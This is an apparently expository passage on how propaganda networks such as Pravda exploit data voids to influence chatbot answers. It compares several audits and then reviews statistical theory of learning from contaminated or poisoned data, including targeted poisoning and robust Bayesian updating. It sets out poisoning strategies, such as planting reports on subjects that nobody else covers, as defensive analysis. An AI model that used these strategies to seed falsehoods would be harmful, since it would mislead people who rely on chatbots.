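For example, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which tracks disinformation online, asked two models whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). GDI regards the claim as false and found it only on sites aligned with the Russian state. Claude Sonnet 5 answered that Russia's defence ministry had announced the capture on 19 July, that every report it found came from Russian state media, and that it could find no independent confirmation. The answer shows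 that the model got the claim from a search.

A *data void* is a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Someone who searches for it sees only what interested parties chose to publish, as readers of the tobacco companies' pamphlet did. A careful learner should ask how probable it is that nobody else would have reported the event if it had happened. Suppose independent observers would have reported the village's capture with probability 0.9 if it had happened, and would have reported it by mistake with probability 0.01 if it had not. Their silence has probability 0.1 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, so it divides the odds on the capture by about 10. If the ministry's announcement multiplies the odds by 3, the combined evidence still counts against the capture.

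A lack of independent reports is evidence against an event only if one would expect such reports had it happened. If nobody monitors the village, independent reports are nearly as likely to be missing after a real capture as after an invented one, and the learner has only the ministry's announcement to go on. Someone who wants to mislead a chatbot therefore gains most by choosing subjects that others ignore.

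*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* includes an experiment on retrieval alone. It gave four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, articles from state media and asked them which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Compared with no articles, the state media articles reduced the models' agreement with the reference answers in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2. Wikipedia articles raised agreement in 7 of 8 settings, but the reference answers also came from Wikipedia, so that comparison favors Wikipedia.

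When each question came with articles only from the country whose language it was in, the models' answers moved toward that country's claims, especially if the articles were in English and written for foreigners. Pooling articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages, but it also gave the lowest agreement with the reference answers.

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia articles that cite a network of pro-Kremlin sites. Developers train models on Wikipedia and chatbots also search it, so a false claim there could reach an answer through either training or search.

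### The Pravda network

The network that DFRLab investigated calls itself Pravda, the Russian word for "truth". It became widely known through an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that it aims to influence chatbots more than human readers. It cites a talk in Moscow in which John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda there, told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide.

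NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each one to ten chatbots in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question and as a request with bad intent. According to the copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22%, and gave no real answer in 18.22%.

Seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a very different figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They submitted 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, five matched very specific Pravda stories, and three concerned broad claims that reputable media had already debunked. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually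 with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

All 34 citations came in response to the ten narrow prompts, and none appeared in the 96 answers to broad claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly data voids and find little sign of "grooming", the deliberate seeding of text for AI systems to pick up. They argue that if Pravda had groomed the models successfully, its sites should appear in answers to all kinds of prompts.

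That inference is too strong. Planted documents should have the most effect where honest ones are missing, whether or not anyone meant to exploit the gap, so successful planting would produce the same pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found. They acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but they think Pravda does not, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk regardless of what other media have covered. This is evidence about the network's strategy, but it does not make the articles any less influential on the few subjects that no other sources cover.

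### Why the audits disagree

Two studies from late 2026 differ even more in their results. GDI put questions about data voids to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large and found that both repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about 70% of their answers. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports a much larger audit of nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models to 6,000 questions, which were generated automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with the Kremlin's narratives even on the propaganda themes, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about the war.

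| Audit | Questions | Answers | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each asked in three ways | 450 | Repeated the claim | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, ten of them narrow | 416 | Supported the claim | 5% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Built from data voids | 256 | Repeated the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
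| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000, from propaganda and news | nearly 90,000 | Agreed with a Kremlin narrative | under 10% |

Greene and Shapiro think earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it was too small. A small audit gives an imprecise estimate, and NewsGuard's was less precise than an audit of 450 independent answers would be, because answers about the same claim tend to resemble each other. If answers about the same claim were perfectly correlated, the audit would be equivalent to only 15 independent observations, and its 34% would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. In that case, chance could explain much of the gap between NewsGuard's result and Greene and Shapiro's, but probably not all of it.

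Lack of scale cannot explain the gap between GDI and Greene and Shapiro. GDI asked the question about Volnoye eight times. If it asked every question eight times, its 128 answers per model covered only 16 questions. Even then, the standard error would be about 11 points, and the gap is 60 points. Errors from small samples also go in both directions, so lack of scale alone would not make earlier audits consistently too alarming, but the choice of questions can.

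An audit's result is an average over its questions, and the averages can differ greatly even if the audits agree about every individual question. Suppose that models repeat the false claim 70% of the time on data voids and 3% of the time elsewhere. An audit that asks only about data voids will report 70%. One in which a tenth of the questions fall into data voids will report

0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 3% = 9.7%

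These shares are invented, but they show that GDI's figure and Greene and Shapiro's could both be right. The language of a question may matter for the same reason. Policy Genome audited six chatbots with seven questions based on Russian disinformation and found that the language used affected how likely an answer was to contain propaganda (Euronews, 2026).

The audits also disagree partly because they score answers differently. GDI's 70% includes answers that attribute the claim to the Russian government and add that nobody has confirmed it, as Claude did for Volnoye. Among answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and flagged or contradicted it in 60%. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and 20%. Answers that presented a claim as true made up about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's, which is much closer to the other audits' results. Alyukov and colleagues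 say that NewsGuard similarly counted claims the chatbots had flagged as disinformation together with those they had simply repeated.

Some audits count citations instead, which is a different measure because a chatbot may cite a propaganda outlet to correct it, or repeat its claims without citing it. According to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue put 300 prompts about the war, in five languages, to four chatbots and found references to Russian state-controlled outlets in nearly one in five answers. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini supported false claims most often, at 13.5%, while nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came from Copilot. GDI found that one of Claude's two ways of searching the web left no citations, so the researchers had to read the answers to work out where the claims came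 from.

Models may also have improved between 2025 and 2026, but that explains little of the difference, since the 5% figure dates from April 2025 and the 70% figure from October 2026. For someone who asks ordinary questions about the war, Greene and Shapiro's audit is the better guide, because it covers far more questions and its lowest rates are for questions drawn from the news. GDI's figures are more relevant to someone who asks about an obscure village after seeing a rumour about it. None of the audits weights its questions by how often people ask them. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies could publish summaries of how people use their chatbots, which would allow researchers to add this weighting.

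The audits also show little about training, because they tested finished chatbots, many of which search the web. A high rate of repetition could come from search alone. Measuring how Pravda's articles changed a model's parameters would require an experiment like the one on Chinese state media, comparing models trained with and without the articles.

### Blocking sources and filling gaps

To address the search route, GDI tested a list of 191 sites that Claude was not to use. The excluded sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for only one with it. But the list made no clear difference to what Claude said. In one condition 10 of the 34 answers agreed with the false claim and in the other 13 did, and GDI considers the sample too small to show a difference. Perhaps other sites had repeated the same claims. Blocking a source does not remove those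 copies, and it adds no honest reports on topics that have few.

Alyukov and colleagues would rather fill the gaps in reliable coverage. They propose that search engines work with reputable news organisations to cover such subjects in advance, and warn both users and the chatbots that rely on search results when a query returns few reliable sources. In the compound example, adding ten honest reports raises the number of planted reports needed from one to seven.

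## Contamination models: how much corruption any learner can withstand

The learner in the compound example assigned zero probability to reports being planted. A learner that allows for bad records can do better, but no method of analysing the same records can exceed a certain limit. Statisticians have studied such limits since the 1960s, when Peter Huber proposed a simple model of bad data.

In *Huber's contamination model*, each record comes with probability 1 − ε from the process P that the learner assumes, and with probability ε from some other process Q:

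process behind the records = (1 − ε)P + εQ

Here ε is the contamination rate. Q can be anything, including random noise, copies of an old mistake or an attacker's best choice, so a method that works for every Q works regardless of what caused the bad records. In the fifty-report example, P yields "harmless" 80% of the time, Q always yields "toxic", and ε is 0.4.

### Limiting the influence of bad records

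Suppose a learner is estimating the average of some measurements. The genuine ones follow the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but 1% of the records are planted and have the value 1,000. The planted records move the mean to about 10. They move the median, the value with half the records on each side, only to about 0.013. Because all the planted values lie above the median, 0.5 ÷ 0.99, or about 50.5%, of the genuine values must lie below it. Raising the planted values to a million would move the mean to about 10,000 but leave the median at 0.013.

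More data does not remove the error of 0.013. After about 10,000 records, the median's random scatter is as small as this error, so collecting more gains little. As contamination rises, the median moves further, to 0.97 with 40% of the records planted on one side and to 2.06 with 49%. At 50%, an attacker can put it anywhere. According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024), no other estimator improves on the median's worst-case error by more than a constant factor at any contamination rate below one half.

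The median resists contamination because it does not depend on how extreme the outlying values are. This doesn't help when each report only says whether a compound is toxic or not. A planted "toxic" report looks exactly like an honest mistake, and the median report is the same as the majority report.

### When two theories become indistinguishable

An attacker defeats every possible method if the records look the same whichever theory is true. For two theories P₁ and P₂, this means finding Q₁ and Q₂ that produce the same mixture R:

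R = (1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂

The attacker can add records but cannot remove honest ones. R must therefore give every possible record at least 1 − ε times the larger of the two probabilities that P₁ and P₂ give it. Summed over all records, these larger probabilities come to 1 + TV, where TV is the *total variation distance*, the biggest difference between the probabilities that the two theories give to any event. The probabilities in R must sum to 1, so the attacker can succeed exactly when (1 − ε)(1 + TV) is at most 1, which rearranges to

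TV ≤ ε ÷ (1 − ε)

*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) derives a general bound on accuracy from this limit. If two possible values of a quantity lead to theories this close together, no estimator can reliably tell which value is right, however many records it has.

In the compound example, the theories give "harmless" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the distance between them is 0.6 and the limit is a contamination rate of 0.375. At that rate, an attacker can make half of the reports "harmless" whichever theory is true.

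In the fifty-report example, 40% of the reports are planted, which is over the limit, and two explanations fit the tally of 24 "harmless" to 26 "toxic" equally well. In both, 24 of the thirty honest reports are correct. Perhaps the compound is harmless and someone planted twenty reports of "toxic". Or perhaps it is toxic, and its manufacturer planted 18 reports of "harmless" and 2 of "toxic" to look less suspicious. A learner cannot tell from the counts which explanation is true, and a larger corpus in the same proportions would not help.

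### Undecided instead of nearly certain

The naive learner, which assumes that every report is honest, also fails at a contamination rate of 37.5%. In this example, allowing for contamination changes a learner's confidence but does not help it find the truth at higher contamination rates.

Huber showed in 1965 that the best test between two theories under contamination still multiplies likelihood ratios, but caps each of them. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give the formula for the cap, which is easy to derive for the compound. If it is harmless, at least 0.8(1 − ε) of the reports will say so. If it is toxic, planted reports can raise the share of "harmless" to 0.2(1 − ε) + ε at most. A report of "harmless" should therefore multiply the odds by no more than

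0.8(1 − ε) ÷ [0.2(1 − ε) + ε]

and a report of "toxic" should divide them by the same number. The table applies this to the larger corpus of 500 reports, in which 260 say "toxic" and 240 say "harmless".

| Contamination rate allowed for | Factor per report | Odds on "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 10¹² to 1 |
| 10% | 2.57 | 160 million to 1 |
| 30% | 1.27 | 120 to 1 |
| 37.5% or more | 1 | even |

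A learner that allows for the true rate of 40% ends with even odds and can report that it is undecided, while the naive learner becomes nearly certain of a false conclusion. If the compound were toxic instead, the undecided learner would still give weight to the theory that predicts harm, so the guardrail described earlier could still act on that theory.

The benefit depends on allowing for enough contamination. A learner that allows for only 30% still becomes more certain of the falsehood as the corpus grows, though more slowly. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that for some pairs of theories, even a slight underestimate of ε causes the sum of the test's two error probabilities to approach 1 as data accumulates, which is no better than ignoring the data.

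Allowing for more contamination than the data contain is safer but can require many more reports. Suppose the learner follows the majority verdict and its two error probabilities must total at most 10%. It needs about a dozen reports to withstand 10% contamination, about 190 for 30%, about 4,700 for 36% and about 42,000 for 37%.

### When nobody knows the contamination rate

A learner rarely knows ε, and this makes its estimates less precise even when every record is honest. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, give the example of a long list of zeros and ones in which 10% are ones. The honest process may produce ones 10% of the time, or it may never produce them and someone planted them all. A learner that cannot rule out 10% contamination must report a range for the honest rate that includes both 0 and 0.1, however long the list is.

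A list of only zeros is much more informative. In Huber's model, an attacker cannot hide a 1 that the honest process produces, so the absence of 1s means that the honest process rarely produces them. A bound from Cho and colleagues implies that a learner that sees 1,000 zeros, and knows only that ε is below one half, can be 95% confident that the honest rate of 1s is under 1.5%.

A learner can compute a median without knowing ε, so it can often make a good estimate without being able to tell how accurate that estimate is. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) shows how much not knowing ε widens confidence intervals for the mean of normally distributed data. If the learner knows that the data are clean, the interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so quadrupling the records halves the width. If the data are clean but the learner does not know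 this, the width shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log n), so a learner with a thousand records would need a trillion to halve it.

### Hiding, replacing and looking first

Huber's attacker only adds records. A propagandist who forwards only the convenient results, as in the tobacco example, hides records, and someone with access to the corpus could replace them. If 80 of a hundred honest reports on the harmless compound are right, an attacker can force a tie by planting 60 reports of "toxic", by hiding 60 of "harmless", or by changing 30 from "harmless" to "toxic". Replacement is twice as efficient because each change removes a true report and adds a false one. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that something similar holds for any two theories: one kind of attacker can do about as much damage as another with a contamination rate at most about twice as high.

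Attackers also differ in what they know. In Huber's model, the attacker chooses Q in advance and draws the planted records independently from it. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) contrasts this with the *strong contamination model*, in which an attacker sees the whole sample before choosing which records to alter and how.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that a learner can cancel most of the advantage an attacker gains from seeing the data before corrupting it. The learner collects a much larger sample and runs its usual method on a random part of it. The attacker sees the larger sample but cannot predict which part the learner will use. This result implies that keeping a dataset secret adds little protection.

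In Blanc and Valiant's proof, the size of the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original. Some increase is unavoidable, as one of their examples shows. A learner estimates how many different items a source draws from, up to a maximum of m. It needs roughly √m records if the attacker decides what to hide without seeing the records, but roughly m if the attacker sees them first. Blanc and Valiant also cite later work on a task with infinitely many possible records, where no amount of extra data makes up for an attacker who sees the records first.

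### Learning a rule from malicious examples

Many learners must find a rule for classifying new cases, which is harder than choosing between two theories. An attacker can still use the same trick of making two truths look identical. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, uses this trick to prove the theorem behind the earlier figure of one in eleven. To guarantee an error rate below *a*, a learner needs a contamination rate below *a* ÷ (1 + *a*). Equivalently, at a contamination rate of ε, it cannot guarantee an error rate below ε ÷ (1 − ε), the same fraction that limits Huber's model.

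A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose two rules disagree only about one kind of case, which makes up 10% of all cases. For every honest example of that kind, the attacker adds another with the opposite label. Every 100 honest examples then come with 10 planted ones, so the contamination rate is one in eleven. The learner sees equal numbers of both labels for the disputed cases, whichever rule is true. If it guesses wrong, it errs on 10% of all cases.

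Kearns and Li's limit is tight for learners that must give a definite answer to every case. A learner that can answer with probabilities does better, because it can assign 50–50 odds to cases of the disputed kind. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that such a learner can bring its error within any chosen margin of half the old limit, or 5% in this example, and that no learner can do better than half. Researchers had known since 1999 that half was the best possible, but their methods either needed more examples than there were possible cases or reduced the error only to six sevenths of the old limit. Blanc's method needs a moderate number of examples.

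Blanc also covers attackers who see the examples and replace a fraction ε of them. The lowest error a learner can guarantee is 2ε with definite answers and 1.5ε with probabilities. It falls to ε if the learner also has the frequency of each kind of case, which it could estimate from trusted unlabelled examples. At 10% contamination, these limits are 20%, 15% and 10%.

### A fixed share of false text

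A learner that writes text, as a language model does, is judged differently, by whether its output is valid. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) study an abstract version of this test in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*. The learner has a list of possible languages, each a set of strings, and reads an endless stream of strings from an unknown one of them, with invalid strings mixed in. From some point on, it must produce only new strings that belong to the true language.

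Mehrotra and colleagues prove that, for every countable list of languages, a learner can eventually produce only valid strings if the invalid share of the stream tends to zero. If that share can stay at some constant level, however low, there is a finite list on which every learner fails. If the "language" is the set of true statements about a subject, there is therefore no general guarantee that a learner trained on a corpus that stays 1% false as it grows will ever stop producing falsehoods.

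The requirements are stricter if the learner must also cover a reasonable part of the language instead of keeping to a small, safe part of it. Infinitely many invalid strings can then defeat it, even if their share of the stream tends to zero. Mehrotra and colleagues restored the guarantee for a vanishing share by assuming that hard examples never come too early in the stream. These are worst-case theorems, in which an adversary chooses the order of the strings, and many particular lists of languages are easier.

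### When honest records are the minority

Once half of the records are planted, they can imitate a complete honest corpus with a different answer. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that a learner can often still narrow the answer down to a few candidates, although statisticians often treat this level of corruption as the point where learning becomes impossible. In *list-decodable learning*, an idea that dates from 2008, the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate.

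Suppose only 10% of the records are genuine. Planted records that resemble the genuine ones cannot move the answer far, while those that differ greatly form separate clusters. To pass for the genuine cluster, a planted one needs about as many records, so the data can contain only about ten clusters of that size, including the genuine one.

Charikar and colleagues bound the error in estimating an average with many coordinates when the learner can return a list of candidate answers. If α is the honest share of the data and σ is the largest standard deviation of the honest data in any direction, then one answer on the list is within about σ/√α of the truth, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10% honest records, σ/√α is about 3.2σ.

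A learner still has to choose from the list. In *semi-verified learning*, it also has a few records that someone has verified as honest. Charikar and colleagues note that the number of verified records needed to choose among m answers grows only with the logarithm of m. Suppose the learner is estimating an average made up of 1,000 numbers and has ten verified records. An estimate from those ten records alone could have a typical error of 10σ, because small errors in 1,000 numbers add up. If the records are only used to choose among the answers on the list, the error can be nearer 3.2σ. By drawing on the untrusted records too, the learner needs far fewer verified records than it would if it learned from those alone.

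The list is less useful in the compound example, where it would contain both "harmless" and "toxic" and so rule out neither. The learner would have to rely entirely on the verified reports. Ten of them, eight "harmless" and two "toxic", would give odds of 4⁶, or about 4,100 to 1, in favour of "harmless", regardless of the other reports. The learner could also decide between the two answers with an *anchor*, a statement verified independently of the sources under judgement, such as a direct measurement of the compound's effects.

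List-decodable learning also needs some honest records. If every record on a question inherits the same mistake, no cluster contains the truth, and neither does the list. Even when the list contains a good answer, that answer may be rough, and choosing it correctly does not make it more precise. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that a longer list can contain a much more accurate answer. How best to combine verified and untrusted records remains an open question.

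### One rate for a whole corpus

Huber's model describes a corpus with a single contamination rate, which hides any concentration of corruption in particular topics. If all the state-coordinated text in the Chinese documents that Waight and colleagues examined were false, the corpus-wide rate of 1.64% would make two theories indistinguishable only if the total variation distance between them were 0.017 or less. For political topics, where the rate was as high as 24%, that threshold would rise to as much as 0.32. A learner that relied on the corpus-wide rate would treat many political questions as settled when its data could not settle them.

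Kearns and Li's error rate is an average, so a learner with an overall error rate of 1% can be wrong about every case on a topic that accounts for 1% of cases. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) describes attacks that exploit this, raising the error on chosen cases from 1% to 50%. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) explains that classical learning theory does not cover such attacks because it assumes that the training data are independent of the case the learner will face, which is false when an attacker plants records to target that case.

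*Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) gives each record its own contamination rate instead of using a single rate for all of them. The learner's guarantees still hold if its estimates of these rates are right to within a constant factor. The paper suggests estimating the rates from past performance, which for a corpus of text would mean checking how often each source has been right before.

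## Robust Bayesian updating: what changing the likelihood buys

A learner that cannot describe how its records went wrong can still change how it updates on them. Some robust methods address doubts about the prior, and others address doubts about the likelihood. In the compound example, the problem is the likelihood, which assigns no probability to planted reports.

### Doubt about the prior

Someone who distrusts a prior can replace it with a set of priors and check whether the conclusion depends on the choice. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied sets of the form

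prior = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

where π₀ is the prior that someone has judged best, ε is the amount of error they think possible in it, and q is any distribution at all, or any distribution from a narrower class. The formula looks like Huber's, but here the contamination is in the prior and the records are taken at face value.

Suppose π₀ gives the two theories about the compound equal probability and ε is 0.1. The prior probability of "toxic" then ranges from 0.45 to 0.55, and its posterior after the fifty reports ranges from 93% to 95%. If ε is 0.9, the prior ranges from 0.05 to 0.95 and the posterior from 46% to 99.7%. This wide posterior range is a useful sign that the evidence is thin. But after 500 reports in the same proportions, every prior in this wider set puts the odds of the false theory above 50 billion to 1.

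The prior enters the calculation once, while every record adds a factor to the likelihood. To end with even odds after 500 reports, a learner would need prior odds of 10¹² to 1 against "toxic". After 5,000 reports, it would need 10¹²⁰ to 1. Berger and Berliner also consider choosing a single prior from the set, the one that makes the data most probable. The contaminated reports are more probable under "toxic", so this choice would raise its prior to 0.55 and make the result slightly worse.

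Gelman and Robert (2012), in *The anti-Bayesian moment and its passing*, complain that critics of Bayesian statistics object to the prior but accept the likelihood, which is the larger assumption. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) offers some mathematical support for worrying less about the prior. It reviews theorems showing that, for given data and a bounded likelihood, a small enough change to the prior changes the posterior by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

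### How much a small change to the likelihood can do

For measurements on a continuous scale, tiny changes to the likelihood can reverse a conclusion. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) call this *brittleness* in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. They start with a set of theories and a prior, and let each theory change as long as the probability of any event moves by less than some small amount. They prove that if the measurements are precise enough, these changes can move the posterior estimate anywhere in the range the original theories allowed, however many data points there are. Two learners with almost identical theories could therefore see the same data and reach opposite conclusions. A related theorem covers a learner that specifies only finitely many features of the unknown distribution, such as its mean and variance.

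Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, illustrate this with four measurements: 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40. Each theory is a smooth probability curve with a different average between 0 and 1. Ordinary updating estimates the average at 0.26, close to the 0.30 that generated the data. They then cut notches in every curve whose average is below 0.99, so that its probability density is zero at exactly those four points. The notches can be so narrow that the curves hardly change, but updating now gives every notched theory zero probability. The estimate rises above 0.99, even though a curve with an average of 0.99 has only about a 10⁻³⁸ probability of producing four measurements of 0.40 or less.

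Wallstrom and Higdon object that nobody could place the notches before seeing the data or would believe in them afterwards. Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, adds that real measurements have limited precision, so they can take only finitely many values, and that any method looks brittle under a large enough set of priors. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) accepts that posteriors are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

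Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst case in any sensitivity analysis depends on the data, so this objection would rule out ever testing a conclusion against a set of priors. They also give an example without notches. If a learner knows the probability of each data point only to within a factor of γ, the odds can be wrong by a factor of up to γ²ⁿ after n points. With a tolerance of 1% (γ = 1.01) and 500 points, that factor is about 21,000. The learner can avoid the problem by considering only theories that give the observed data the same probability, but then it can't learn anything from the data.

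*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) traces brittleness to the theorem's measure of closeness, which compares two theories over all possible data. The posterior depends only on the probabilities the theories give to the observed data. If those probabilities are also close, the posterior is stable again. In Error Statistics' *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013), published four months after Wallstrom and Higdon's paper, the statistician Larry Wasserman wrote that he considered the brittleness challenge unanswered.

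The compound example is not brittle in this sense. Lowering the assumed reliability of each report from 0.8 to 0.79 reduces the odds on the falsehood after 500 reports from 1.1×10¹² to about 3×10¹¹. The likelihood is badly wrong, and no small adjustment to it will correct the conclusion.

A text corpus may be more exposed because the number of possible documents, though finite, is so large that each has a minute probability. Two theories can therefore be close overall and still assign very different probabilities to the documents in the corpus. Wallstrom and Higdon's objection applies only to theories tuned to the data, but an attacker can instead write documents that a known theory makes improbable.

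### Tempering and coarsening

Owhadi and colleagues suggest that robust inference may call for coarser models. The crudest version leaves the theories alone and weakens their likelihoods. In *tempering*, the learner raises each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihoodᵑ

An exponent of 1 on the likelihood gives Bayes' rule, and an exponent of 0 ignores the data. With an exponent of 0.1, ten reports count as one. The surplus of 20 "toxic" reports in the 500-report corpus then counts as 2, and the odds are 16 to 1 instead of 10¹² to 1.

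After tempering, the learner still favours the falsehood. If the priors are even, tempering cannot change which theory is ahead, because the larger likelihood stays larger at any power above zero. A fixed exponent only delays extreme confidence, since 5,000 reports bring the odds for the falsehood back to 10¹² to 1. Tempering also discards most of the evidence in honest reports, so the thirty honest reports now support the truth at only 12 to 1.

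Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive an exponent that shrinks as the data grow. They imagine a set of ideal records that one of the theories did produce, of which the learner sees a slightly corrupted copy. Instead of asking how probable the observed records are, the learner asks how probable it is that the ideal records lie within some distance of them. The distance is the relative entropy between the observed and ideal frequencies. Since nobody knows how much corruption to expect, Miller and Dunson treat the permitted distance as random, with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1/α. The resulting *coarsened posterior* is approximately a tempered one with the exponent

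η = α ÷ (α + n)

where n is the number of records. When n is much smaller than α, this is close to Bayes' rule. As n grows, the total weight of the records, n × η, approaches α, so a corpus of any size counts for at most α records.

With α at 50, the 500 reports give odds of about 12 to 1 for "toxic", and no corpus in the same proportions can raise them above 16 to 1. The ceiling depends on how lopsided the reports are. With the same α, honest reports alone could raise the odds on the truth as high as 10¹⁸ to 1. This combination would be attractive if the attacker could plant no more than 40% of the reports, but if half are planted, the ceiling on the falsehood rises to about a million to 1.

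The value of α should reflect the expected corruption. In Miller and Dunson's example, a learner tests whether a coin is fair, and errors might shift the share of heads by about 0.02. With natural logarithms, the relative entropy is then about 2 × 0.02², or 0.0008, and setting 1/α equal to this gives α = 1,250. When the data contained 51% heads, an ordinary Bayesian learner eventually rejected the fair coin, while a learner using the coarsened posterior continued to favour it. Both rejected it at 56% heads, a larger shift than α was set to tolerate.

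For the compound, the same rule gives a much smaller α. Contamination at 40% lowers the share of "harmless" reports from 0.8 to 0.48, a relative entropy of about 0.25, so α should be about 4. The odds on "toxic" then never exceed 1.25 to 1, which is close to the even odds that a contamination model gives. But even unlimited honest reports could never raise the odds on the truth above 28 to 1. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that the method's main disadvantage is that the posterior is vaguer than it needs to be when there is less corruption than expected.

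The learner also has to coarsen all its records at once. Suppose it instead receives the 500 reports in ten batches of fifty, coarsens each batch with α at 50, and uses each posterior as the next prior. The exponent is then 0.5 for every batch, and the odds in favor of the falsehood reach 4¹⁰, about a million to 1.

### Generalised Bayes and the choice of exponent

Tempering belongs to a larger family called *generalised Bayes*. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, propose the update

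posterior ∝ prior × exp(−w × loss)

where the loss measures how badly a theory did on the records and w sets how heavily the records count against the prior. Log loss with w at 1 gives Bayes' rule, and log loss with a smaller w gives tempering.

They treat the posterior as the distribution a learner chooses to minimise its expected loss on the records plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. They require that updating on two records together give the same posterior as updating on one and then the other. They prove that only the Kullback–Leibler divergence meets this requirement as the penalty, and the formula follows. Coarsening in batches breaks the requirement, because the exponent depends on how many records arrive together.

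Researchers disagree about whether generalised Bayes produces a set of beliefs. Bissiri and colleagues say it does, while *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) argues that it is better understood as a way of choosing decisions, and that it amounts to updating beliefs only when the loss is log loss. This could matter for a guardrail that compares a probability of harm with a threshold, because a number produced with another loss may not be a probability in the sense the threshold requires.

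The analyst also has to choose the weight w. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) points out that a loss can be any size, whereas probabilities must sum to 1. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to set w, such as deciding how many records the prior should count as, but none of these methods tests for signs that the theories are wrong.

Grünwald and van Ommen designed SafeBayes to choose the exponent from the data. It tries a decreasing series of exponents, starting at 1. For each exponent, it goes through the records in order. At each step, it forms a tempered posterior from the records so far and computes the average log loss on the next record for a theory drawn at random from that posterior. It then selects the exponent with the smallest total loss.

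Ordinary Bayesian scoring averages the theories' predictions before taking the log loss. This can hide a bad posterior, because a mixture of poor theories sometimes predicts well even when none of them does alone. SafeBayes scores each theory separately, so a posterior spread over theories that disagree gets a bad score. In the curve-fitting simulation where an ordinary Bayesian learner favored ever more complicated curves, SafeBayes chose an exponent of about 0.4 after 100 data points and predicted very well. Choosing the exponent by the ordinary Bayesian score tended to give a value near 1 and did not help.

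SafeBayes helps a learner reach the theory closest to the process that produced the records. In the compound example, that theory is "toxic". If the reports arrive in random order, an exponent of 1 is best on average because it moves weight to "toxic" fastest. SafeBayes would therefore tend to leave the odds at 10¹² to 1 in favor of "toxic", even though it is false.

### Discounting improbable records

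Tempering reduces the weight of every record equally. Other methods mainly reduce the weight of records that a theory makes very improbable. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025) lists heavy-tailed likelihoods among the classical Bayesian ways to do this. A heavy-tailed distribution gives extreme values much more probability than the normal distribution does.

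Suppose a learner is estimating an average from measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and one record lies 1,000 units from the rest. Under a normal likelihood, moving the estimate one unit toward that record raises the record's log-likelihood by about 1,440 bits, enough to outweigh a great many honest records. Under a Student-t likelihood with four degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed choice, the gain is about 0.007 bits.

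Divergence-based posteriors apply the same idea to any set of theories. For a theory that gives record x the probability p(x), the *β-divergence* (or density power divergence) replaces the log of p(x) with

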